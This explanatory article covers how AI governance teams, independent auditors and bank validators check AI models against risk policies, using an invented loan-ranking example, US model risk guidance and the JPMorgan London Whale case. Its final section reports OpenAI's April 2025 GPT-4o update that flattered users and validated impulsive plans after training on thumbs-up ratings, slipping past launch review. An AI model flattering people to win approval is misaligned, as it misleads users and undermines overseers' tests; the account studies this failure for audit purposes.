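# How AI governance teams and independent auditors check deployed systems against risk policies

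## Who checks an AI system, and against what

An organisation that uses AI to make or support decisions usually has a written risk policy, which lists the risks it accepts, the controls it requires for the rest, and the people who decide. A control is a measure meant to keep a risk within the policy, such as a test before launch, a human review or an alarm.

Two groups check whether the running system complies. A governance team inside the organisation keeps the inventory of AI systems, reviews launches and changes, and follows up problems. An independent auditor from outside reports a conclusion that others, such as customers, regulators and investors, can rely on. ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a systematic, independent and documented process. The auditor gathers objective evidence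 and judges how far the organisation fulfils a set of requirements, which ISO calls the audit criteria. The guidelines are for management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, objectives and processes, but ISO allows other uses if the auditors have the right competence. The guidelines' vocabulary also works well enough for AI.

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to rank applications for personal loans. A language model reads each applicant's payslips and fills in the income, and the ranking model then estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The highest-ranked applications enter a fast lane and are approved the same day. Loan officers read the rest and approve or refuse each one. The bank's risk policy has one sentence about who gets into the fast lane: the model must be fair.

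### Turning "fair" into something testable

An auditor can do very little with that sentence. Two careful people could read the same records and reach opposite verdicts, whereas ISO wants auditors who work separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. So the governance team has to rewrite it with a measure, a threshold, a population, a period and an owner. Its new version might run like this:

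> Each calendar quarter, among complete personal loan applications, the share of applicants under 30 who enter the fast lane must be at least 80 percent of the share among applicants aged 30 or over. The head of consumer lending answers for the result and must report any miss to the governance team within ten working days.

Each detail in the rule closes a loophole. If the rule named no population, the lending department could leave out applications that came through brokers. If it named no period, the department could hide a bad quarter in a good year's results. If it made nobody responsible for the result, no one would have to act on a failed test. Age groups are also practical to test because the bank has every applicant's date of birth on file. A similar rule about ethnicity might need data that the bank doesn't hold.

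The governance team can now compare the two groups. Suppose that in the first quarter, 700 of 2,000 applicants under 30 enter the fast lane (35 percent), as do 2,000 of 5,000 older applicants (40 percent). The team divides 35 by 40 and gets 0.875, so the model passes.

The model would fail a different and equally reasonable test. Suppose the board cared mainly that reliable borrowers get the same treatment whatever their age. The natural measure would then be the share of fast-lane applicants among people who received a loan and kept up their payments for a year. Say that 1,100 younger borrowers kept up their payments. The model had sent 665 of them to the fast lane, and loan officers had approved the other 435 by hand from further down the list. The fast-lane share is then about 60 percent for younger borrowers, compared with 80 percent (1,920 out of 2,400) for older ones. The ratio is now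 0.76, which is below the threshold, even though the model and the applicants are the same.

Neither number is the one correct measure of fairness. The repayment test has drawbacks too, because the bank must wait a year for the result and the data leave out reliable people it refused. Someone has to choose between the tests and record that choice, preferably before seeing the results.

People disagree about who should choose the criteria. If the bank chooses, it can pick a test it knows it will pass. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria themselves. They also point out that confirming a company's claims is worth little when the claims are trivial, and they want auditors to judge companies against law and good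 practice as well. But an auditor who sets the criterion after the fact is writing policy, and the bank could fairly complain that it never had a chance to comply. A sensible compromise is to test the bank against its own rule and report separately where that rule falls short of an outside standard. ISO's guidance allows this, since it lists an organisation's own policies, legal requirements and published standards as possible criteria, alone or in combination.

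### The three lines inside the bank

The usual framework for describing who does what inside an organisation is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The IIA published a new version on July 8, 2026, among its *Statements of Position*.

The first line is management and operations, which here means the data scientists who built the ranking model and the lending department that runs it. They own the risk and operate the controls, so they are responsible for computing the age ratio each week and acting when it falls.

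The governance team belongs to the second line, which provides expertise, monitoring and challenge. The team turned "fair" into a rule, and it questions the data scientists before each launch. Second-line staff may also validate a model, which means that people who did not build it check that it is sound and fit for its use.

Internal audit is the third line. Its staff check whether everyone else did their part, rather than monitoring the model day to day. For example, they might pick some past changes to the model and ask for proof that the governance team reviewed them. Internal audit reports to the board, which helps it raise problems without undue influence from management (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

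In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, Norman Marks welcomes the change in the second line's role from "overseeing" the first line to supporting it, but objects that the IIA has made the second line so broad that it is hard to tell who is outside it. The 2013 edition of the model named examples, such as compliance, quality and risk management, but the 2026 edition names none. Marks's test case is information security, whose staff design and run controls and also advise everyone else on theirs.

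The same objection applies to AI governance teams. Suppose the bank's governance team builds the dashboard that computes the age ratio, and the lending department comes to rely on it. The team is then running a control, which makes it a poor judge of whether the control works. What a team is called matters less to an auditor than who runs each control and who checks it, because if the same person does both, there is no independent check.

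The IIA calls for safeguards to protect internal audit's independence when the head of internal audit takes on second-line duties. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) also repeats the IIA's professional standard that the head of internal audit must coordinate with other assurance providers, inside and outside the organisation, and consider relying on their work.

### The outside auditor and other outside checks

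Internal audit is independent of the lending department, but the bank still pays its salaries. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit functions too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance on their own, which is the argument for bringing in an independent auditor.

ISO classifies audits by who carries them out. An internal audit is a first-party audit, even though a bank's internal audit department is called its third line. A second-party audit comes from someone with an interest in the organisation, such as an investor who sends people to examine the model before buying the bank's loans. A third-party audit comes from an independent auditing organisation or a government authority. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a third party as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system.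 Taken literally, that would include the bank's own internal auditors, although the rest of the paper's argument is plainly about outsiders. A reader who sees "third-party" in a company's report may therefore need to check who employed the auditors.

Evaluation and verification both resemble auditing. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any work that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, such as computing the ratio of 0.875. They use "verification" for confirming a specific claim. For example, if the bank promises on its website that a loan officer reads every application before a refusal, somebody can verify that from the logs. An audit draws on both and adds a set of criteria, a trail of evidence and a conclusion for people who weren't present.

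In a red-team exercise, people try to make the system fail. At the bank, they might submit made-up applications and change one detail at a time to see whether a different job title moves a weak application into the fast lane. A successful attempt proves that the weakness exists but gives little idea of how often real applicants run into it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) follows the US cybersecurity agency CISA in treating red teaming as one part of a wider programme of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It also recommends looking beyond immediate outputs to slower effects, such as changes in how people behave. At the bank, for example, applicants might start sharing tips online about which job titles do well.

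An audit can lead to certification. A certification body examines the bank against a published standard and issues a certificate if the bank meets it. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, covers how an organisation manages AI, so the bank could be certified under it while failing its own 80 percent rule.

A regulator's inspection may use the same methods as an audit, and ISO counts statutory and regulatory audits as third-party audits. But a regulator's authority comes from the law, so the bank does not hire it or negotiate the questions with it, and an adverse finding can lead to a penalty.

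### Criteria, scope, evidence and conclusion

Suppose the bank now hires an audit firm, which takes two criteria from the risk policy. The first is the 80 percent rule. The second requires the governance team to review every change to the model or its surrounding software before release.

The parties then agree on the audit scope, which ISO defines as the extent and boundaries of the audit. It generally covers locations (including virtual ones), organisational units, activities, processes and the time period. Here the scope is the payslip reader and version 3 of the ranking model, for personal loans only, from January to March. Leaving out the bank's credit-card model may be reasonable, but a clean report on personal loans then doesn't support any claim about "AI at the bank". Brundage and colleagues call this mistake portfolio blindness, where the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved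 system and readers take the result as a verdict on the whole organisation. They are writing about AI developers, but a bank with a dozen models has the same problem.

ISO asks for evidence that is relevant to the criteria and that the auditor can verify, whether records, statements of fact or other information. If a lending manager says "we check the ratio every week", the auditor has reason to ask for the dated results. The auditor will also want to recompute the ratio from the application log instead of copying it from the dashboard, which may be wrong.

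The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants, separates the quantity of evidence from its quality in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). For example, a million rows from a test server are poor evidence about the live system. The IAASB also distinguishes two arrangements that are easy to confuse in a finished report. The auditor does the measuring in a direct engagement, while in an attestation engagement the bank (or someone else) measures and the auditor checks the result.

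Auditors have limited time, so they usually work from samples and accept some risk of a wrong conclusion. At the bank, the firm draws 20 of the quarter's 60 changes and finds that three have no record of a review. Comparing evidence with criteria produces findings, which ISO divides into conformity and nonconformity. The bank conforms to the 80 percent rule but not to the review rule. The audit conclusion is the overall result after the auditor has considered all the findings. ISO also says the report should mention significant obstacles, such as the bank being slow to hand over the logs, and any disagreement that the auditor and the bank could not settle.

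How far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion depends on the level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states positively that the bank met the 80 percent rule. Limited assurance involves less work and leaves a higher risk, so the auditor says only, roughly, that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the bank had missed the threshold. Both results can look clean to someone skimming the reports, but with limited assurance the auditor may have found nothing partly because they looked in fewer places. The IAASB still requires limited assurance to raise readers' confidence by a clearly meaningful amount. If an auditor can't reach the promised level, and qualifying the conclusion wouldn't solve the problem, they must decline to give one or withdraw. Brundage and colleagues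 propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for frontier AI companies.

### Auditing procedures and auditing behaviour

Of the bank's two criteria, the review rule concerns procedure, so the auditor can test it without running the model. To test the 80 percent rule, the auditor has to examine the model's behaviour but doesn't need to know who approved what.

Either kind of audit can mislead on its own. A bank might have a signature on every form and still have a ratio of 0.6, while another might have a healthy ratio this quarter by luck and no way to notice when it drops. Kim and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Jakob Mökander, describe "process audits" and "technology-oriented audits" as two active strands of research, with little exchange between researchers in the two. They reserve the word "audit" for work on a system's outcomes, usually done after launch to find faults, and use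 "assurance" for a combined and more constructive examination over the system's whole life. ISO's definition of an audit is broad enough to cover both.

Kim and colleagues set five design requirements for third-party assurance. It should:

- examine both the process and its outcomes;
- cover every stage of a system's life and everyone involved, including end-users and affected communities;
- give the assessor clear instructions;
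- produce concrete recommendations;
- come with evidence that it is usable and effective.

Few existing tools meet the last requirement. Earlier research by some of the same people found that about two-thirds of responsible AI tools lacked even suggestive evidence that they worked in practice.

The prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out how involved each role, from leaders to affected communities, should be at each stage. An interview protocol supplies questions for each role. A maturity matrix grades each topic on both process and outcome, using a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, when assessing whether a system fits the way an organisation works, the process grade depends on whether the team studied how people do the task today, and the outcome grade depends on whether the finished system suits the business. The fourth part is a report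 template with an overall grade. The lowest of the four overall grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which is a good idea because a company that withholds its records still gets a grade.

The team tried the prototype on two real systems, a document-tagging tool at a large private firm (four interviews) and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency (seven interviews). It also interviewed six practitioners after a ten-minute presentation of the framework. The interviews turned up real problems. A designer of the tagging tool described "building something that no one was asking for", and a leader on the same project attributed this to pressure to be seen doing something with AI. At the housing agency, three successive teams had worked on the model, and one interviewee struggled to answer questions about work done long before. Any auditor who relies on interviews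 will run into such gaps in memory, which is a strong reason to ask for documents written at the time.

The pilots are a weak test of the five requirements, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of the gaps. They collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they barely tested the half of the grading that concerns outcomes. The firm had already retired the tagging tool and the housing tool was still in testing, so neither pilot examined a system in live use. Members of the research team applied the framework themselves, so the pilots can't show whether someone outside the team would reach the same grades. Part of the funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services. The pilots support the modest claim that structured interviews by outsiders can reveal problems worth fixing.

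Lack of demand for third-party assurance may be the harder obstacle. One of the six practitioners, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, since internal teams know the business and the system better. That is a fair point, but internal teams' greater knowledge doesn't help an outsider decide whether to believe them.

### Four ways a system changes after the check

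The audit firm's conclusion is about January to March. The bank goes on lending in April, and from then on the system can move away from the one that the auditor examined in four ways:

- **New inputs.** The bank advertises to students, and applicants arrive with shorter credit histories than any in the training data.
- **A changed relation between inputs and outcomes.** A large local employer starts laying people off, and a steady job there no longer predicts repayment.
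- **Retraining or a new version.** The data scientists retrain the model on more recent loans, and some applicants who would have entered the fast lane no longer do.
- **A change in the surrounding software or instructions.** An engineer rewords the instructions for the payslip reader, which begins to leave out overtime pay.

"Drift" commonly means changes over time in a system's inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in its performance. Brundage and colleagues add the term "configuration drift" for changes around an unchanged model, such as new instructions, filters or tools.

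The bank would notice these changes at different speeds. It can spot unusual applicants within days by comparing them with last year's. It can identify a retrained model from release records, if someone keeps them. The layoffs take longer to detect, because the applications look the same as before and the bank learns of the trouble only when borrowers miss payments. The reworded instructions may be the easiest to overlook, since the ranking model is the same and an engineer might not think of a few edited sentences as a change to the model. The bank's review rule therefore has to cover the surrounding software as well.

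Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to include expiry conditions. Each report would specify the model version, configuration and deployment it covers, and its conclusion would lapse or go back for review when any of these changed materially. They would also match the timing of checks to the pace of change, with governance checked perhaps once or twice a year, technical decisions checked after each major release or incident, and settings and user behaviour monitored continuously by automated tools. Financial auditors have working thresholds for what counts as a material change, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have not yet agreed on any. If the bank retrains its model every month, a strict threshold would void each report within a month, while a loose one would let the reworded payslip instructions through without review.

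## How banks validate their own models

American banks have the oldest well-developed system for checking their own models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued the much broader *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers usually call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. It covered a model's development, use, validation and governance, and stayed in force for 15 years.

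The two agencies defined model risk as the potential for harm when people base decisions on model outputs that are incorrect or misused. Even a sound model can therefore be risky. For example, the invented bank's ranking model might work well for personal loans but cause harm if the lending department uses it for small businesses.

### The rules since April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with a shorter version. The FDIC had adopted SR 11-7 in 2017. The Federal Reserve sent the new guidance to its supervisors as letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the 1997 credit scoring guidance and the model risk booklet in the OCC's examiners' handbook.

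The new text, which the Federal Reserve publishes under the old title, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps most of the old ideas but has less force. The agencies now promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poorly managed model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

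The principles apply to statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, including most machine-learning models that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because they consider both novel and rapidly evolving. At the invented bank, the principles would cover the ranking model but not the language model that reads payslips. But the ranking model takes its income figures from the language model, and the agencies count the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk. Anyone who validates the ranking model properly therefore has to find out how often the language model gets an income wrong.

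The agencies also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, but had not yet done so in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). In November the OCC (2026) issued its examiners a framework that mainly covers generative and agentic systems and calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, regardless of how technically sophisticated it is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

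The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. The framework does, however, give them a good idea of what examiners may ask. A bank might document who can start a system, which data it can access and when a person must step in. It might also adapt its validation to systems that give different answers to the same question, or that a vendor updates continuously.

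Without waiting for the framework, examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers, which their umbrella group published in September (*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape, 2026).

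### From inventory to revalidation

Validators can only check models they know about, so the work starts with an inventory. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted a specific party in each bank to list every model in the firm, including any still in development or recently retired. Each entry would cover the model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the model should remain valid. A variant that needed its own validation would get its own entry. The 2026 text describes inventories as common industry practice and lets each bank decide most of what to record.

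The bank then decides how much checking each model needs, often by sorting models into risk tiers. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 text, this depends first on materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the model's output) with purpose (what the bank uses the model for). The bank also considers inherent risk, which grows with the model's complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions. An immaterial model may need little more than an inventory entry and an occasional check that it is still immaterial. A model that selects applicants for same-day loan approval would probably belong in the top tier. The lending department has a reason to argue for a lower tier, so the governance team should make the final decision.

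For a top-tier model, validators first review the concept. They read the developers' documentation and ask why the developers chose these variables, what they assumed, and whether the people in the training data resemble future applicants. The invented bank only has repayment records for people who received loans, so its validators would ask how the developers accounted for the applicants it refused. Validators also change the inputs slightly. If a 2 percent rise in income moves an applicant from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the model is unstable. The 2026 text allows interpretability measures, or a comparison with other models, where a review of the underlying theory is less practical. These alternatives are useful for machine-learning models, which often have no theory to review.

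Next, the validators back-test the model by comparing its forecasts with what happened during a period the developers did not use. The test has to match the forecast's horizon, so a model that predicts default within a year needs a year of repayments. Developers usually also set aside some of their original data for testing, but the Federal Reserve and OCC did not accept this as a substitute for back-testing. They also warned that a single test is rarely enough. A model might rank borrowers correctly by risk but underestimate everyone's risk, or predict the average correctly but get the ranking wrong.

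Approval often comes with conditions. For example, the validators might restrict the fast lane to loans under $10,000 until they have the first year of repayment data. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was supposed to keep a model with significant deficiencies out of use, or constrain it very tightly, until it had fixed them. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix, the bank was supposed to reject the model. The 2026 text has no sentence about rejection. Both texts let a bank use a model before validation is complete if the bank tells the model's users and adds other controls. The 2011 text gave a shortage of data as an example of a reason for doing this, whereas the 2026 text gives "an urgent business need", which is much easier to claim.

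Once the model is live, staff monitor it. They check that its inputs are still accurate and that only authorised people can change the code, and they compare its outputs with those of another model. They also study overrides, where employees set aside the model's output. If overrides keep improving the results, the model probably needs revision. The invented bank's loan officers provided similar evidence when they approved 435 reliable young borrowers by hand.

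The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, though the review could simply confirm earlier work. It also called for validation after any material change and recommended full revalidation at a fixed interval. The 2026 text sets no interval, and the timing depends on the model and how often it changes. A bank that wants to replace a model with an adjusted version can test both versions' forecasts against the same real outcomes. In 2011 the agencies thought an adjusted model that did not beat the original probably needed more work before replacing it.

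Banks also buy models from vendors, who may keep the code secret. Banks still have to validate their own use of these models, so they rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output changes, comparing each model with others and checking its results for their own customers.

### Who can refuse a model

The Federal Reserve and OCC's guiding principle for managing model risk is "effective challenge", which they defined in 2011 as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus grows with the loan book has the wrong incentives. Competent validators understand the lending business as well as the mathematics.

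Validators need influence to be able to refuse a model, and it comes from written authority, rank and the support of senior managers. The 2011 guidance called for validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate problems, and for risk-control staff to have authority to restrict a model's use. An auditor can test validators' influence by looking for cases in which the bank changed or restricted a model because of a validation. If a team has approved 200 models in a row without conditions, it has probably stopped asking hard questions or the bank ignores its findings, though the models may all have been excellent.

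The agencies observed that people who use a model are less likely to question results that benefit them, and may think the model is low-risk simply because its results look favourable. That is one reason to put validators in the second line of defence, separate from the business that wants the model. Internal audit then checks that the validations took place and that the model inventory is complete. Auditors who did some of the validation should not help judge the whole system.

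### An alarm that misses a failed model

Credit departments often monitor their models with the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of scores has moved since development. The bank divides the scores into bands and computes:

> Index = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

The expected shares usually come from the development data and the actual shares from recent customers. Suppose the invented bank has just lent to 10,000 people:

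| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution is negative and a fall in one band can't cancel a rise in another. Banks customarily investigate when the index is above 0.1. The index here is 0.063, which is below that threshold.

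The 0.1 threshold is a rule of thumb that appears in neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance. It is also the same for every sample size. With ten bands and 100 customers, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09.

A more serious problem is that the formula contains no information about who repaid. Suppose that many borrowers with high scores worked for the large local employer that is now laying people off. A year later the results look like this:

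| Score band | Borrowers | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 240 (6%) |
| Middle | 3,000 | 150 (5%) | 150 (5%) |
| Low | 3,000 | 300 (10%) | 300 (10%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 530 | 690 |

Defaults are 30 percent higher than predicted, and borrowers in the high band are now riskier than those in the middle band. The model has failed at its main job of choosing people for the fast lane, yet the index is still 0.063. It would be zero if the three shares had stayed at 50, 30 and 20 percent, however many people defaulted. Conversely, an advertising campaign for students might push the index well above 0.1 even while borrowers in every band default at the predicted rate.

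The index is still useful because it is available immediately, whereas a proper back-test of this model takes a year. During that year, the bank can watch early signs such as payments missed in the first three months. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended using such early-warning measures alongside back-testing, but not in place of it.

### What went wrong at JPMorgan

It is hard to tell how well validation works in general. US bank examiners' findings are confidential, so most of the public evidence comes from failures large enough to attract investigators. When validators stop a bad model before launch, the public doesn't hear about it, so the available evidence may make validation look worse than it is.

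One of the best-documented failures came in 2012, less than a year after the agencies issued SR 11-7. The chief investment office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in what became known as the London Whale trades. Its value-at-risk model estimated how much a portfolio could lose over a short period at a given level of confidence. The model did not use AI, but it needed the same kind of validation as models that do.

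The Senate report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes the change of model in a passage that the finance blog Naked Capitalism reprinted in *Senate "Whale" Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). Analysts concluded that the existing model overstated risk. In late January 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office hurriedly adopted a new one while it was over both its own risk limit and the bank-wide limit. The bank should have obtained the OCC's approval but did not. According to Insider Monkey's summary of the Senate's findings, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the new model halved measured risk overnight.

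The finance magazine CFO reported that a risk committee had approved the model but that the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculations. Staff ran them on spreadsheets, a process that an internal review group found "error prone". One formula contained a mistake that lowered the reported risk (Treasury & Risk, *Spreadsheet Snags*, 2013). To measure a relative change, the spreadsheet subtracted the old rate from the new one and divided by their sum instead of their average, which halved every result. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, appeared as 4.8 percent instead of 9.5 percent.

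The bank had other chances to catch the problem. A different risk model indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, but a key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to Insider Monkey. Some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, CFO reported. Senate investigators also criticised the OCC for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013).

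The 2011 guidance already warned about spreadsheets and about users who accept convenient results. JPMorgan's failure is therefore weak evidence against the guidance, but it shows that a bank can have a written standard and a formal approval without any effective challenge. The 2026 guidance may make the spreadsheet problem easier to overlook, because its definition of a model excludes the kind of simple arithmetic done in spreadsheets. A value-at-risk model would still count as a model, but a validator who skipped the arithmetic would miss a mistake like JPMorgan's.

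### The complaint about delay and paperwork

Many bankers saw SR 11-7 as an obstacle. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, said it had created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and held back innovation, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). The site adds that banks could not get a clear answer on whether a large language model added to a system counted as a "model", and that validators applied yearly reviews to models that updated in real time. The OCC (2026) announced the new guidance as part of an effort to reduce "unnecessary burden". The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says that SR 11-7 addressed the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models. For example, a bank gets no benefit from a better fraud detector during a six-month wait for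 approval.

Critics are right that a yearly review is too slow for a model that changes every week and often unnecessary for one that never changes. It makes more sense to tie reviews to changes in the model and to its results. But the 2011 guidance already allowed banks to adjust the work to a model's importance, and some of the burden came from how people applied it. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that community banks did not need to validate their models every year, and that examiners would not criticise them solely for how often they validated models if their approach suited their risks (FindKnowDo, *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*).

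The complaint about paperwork is weaker. The Federal Reserve and OCC acknowledged in 2011 that documentation takes time and that people who know a model well may not see its value. They wanted enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and where it fails. The housing agency whose model had passed through three teams could have used such a record, and JPMorgan adopted its model too quickly.

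Others worry that the agencies have now loosened oversight too much. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged them to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that they could hinder oversight of AI-related risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). A group of state attorneys general also wants Congress to reverse the federal agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

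The change in enforcement also affects validators inside the bank. Under SR 11-7, a validator who refused a model could warn the head of lending that examiners might criticise the bank for overruling the decision. The validator can now credibly give that warning only if using the model would break the law or be an unsafe or unsound practice. Otherwise, the refusal will hold only if the bank's own risk policy gives the validator the authority to refuse models.

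## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, even though some of the company's expert testers thought something was wrong with it. The testers were in much the same position as a bank validator who has no authority to reject a model. The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, so that it flattered people and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

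Most of the public record comes from OpenAI, which published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### How the update passed review

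OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same model name. It made each update partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

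For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down usually marks a real mistake, but users also tend to give higher ratings to responses that agree with them.

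Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They then tested these on some users. Users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI's review had four main parts:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
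| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Expert testing | Long conversations with experienced staff, known as "vibe checks" | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings and usage among a small number of real users | Users seemed to like it |

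OpenAI tested for severe risks, such as help with bioweapons, only in models that might be at the frontier. It limited red teaming to those models and risky new products.

The accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Employees told them the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never wrote it into the test results, and an auditor would want to see the dated messages to check this.

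OpenAI chose to launch because the A/B test had gone well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

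The restored version, GG, dated from late March and also had problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. A rollback is a weak control if nobody has checked the older version for the same fault, and OpenAI had no test for it.

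### Who could have stopped the launch

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI had not turned that guidance into a launch test with a threshold. Such a test was feasible, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The A/B test was also much weaker evidence than it looked, because it measured the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had partly trained the model on. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore do well in it. Choosing the most popular of several candidates made this worse by favouring the version that flattered people most effectively. OpenAI gave the least weight to the expert testers, the only people in the review whose judgement did not depend on whether users enjoyed the conversation.

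A failed safety evaluation could block a launch under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI used evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and the expert testers could only advise. OpenAI did not say in either of its accounts who made the final decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update when the share of users returning each day or week had become an important measure of success. Regardless of who made the decision, this arrangement fell short of the effective challenge that US bank regulators look for.

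In OpenAI's defence, testers' sense that an update is "slightly off" is a weak reason to cancel months of work, and the public knows about this case because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that then caused no trouble. Still, instead of cancelling the update or launching it to everyone, OpenAI could have kept the A/B test running while someone wrote a sycophancy test, or released the update to volunteers first. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a bank that sorted models by exposure would have put any change to the default model in its top tier, however subtle it seemed.

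### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do so on the basis of testers' impressions if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process;
- give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early;
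- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

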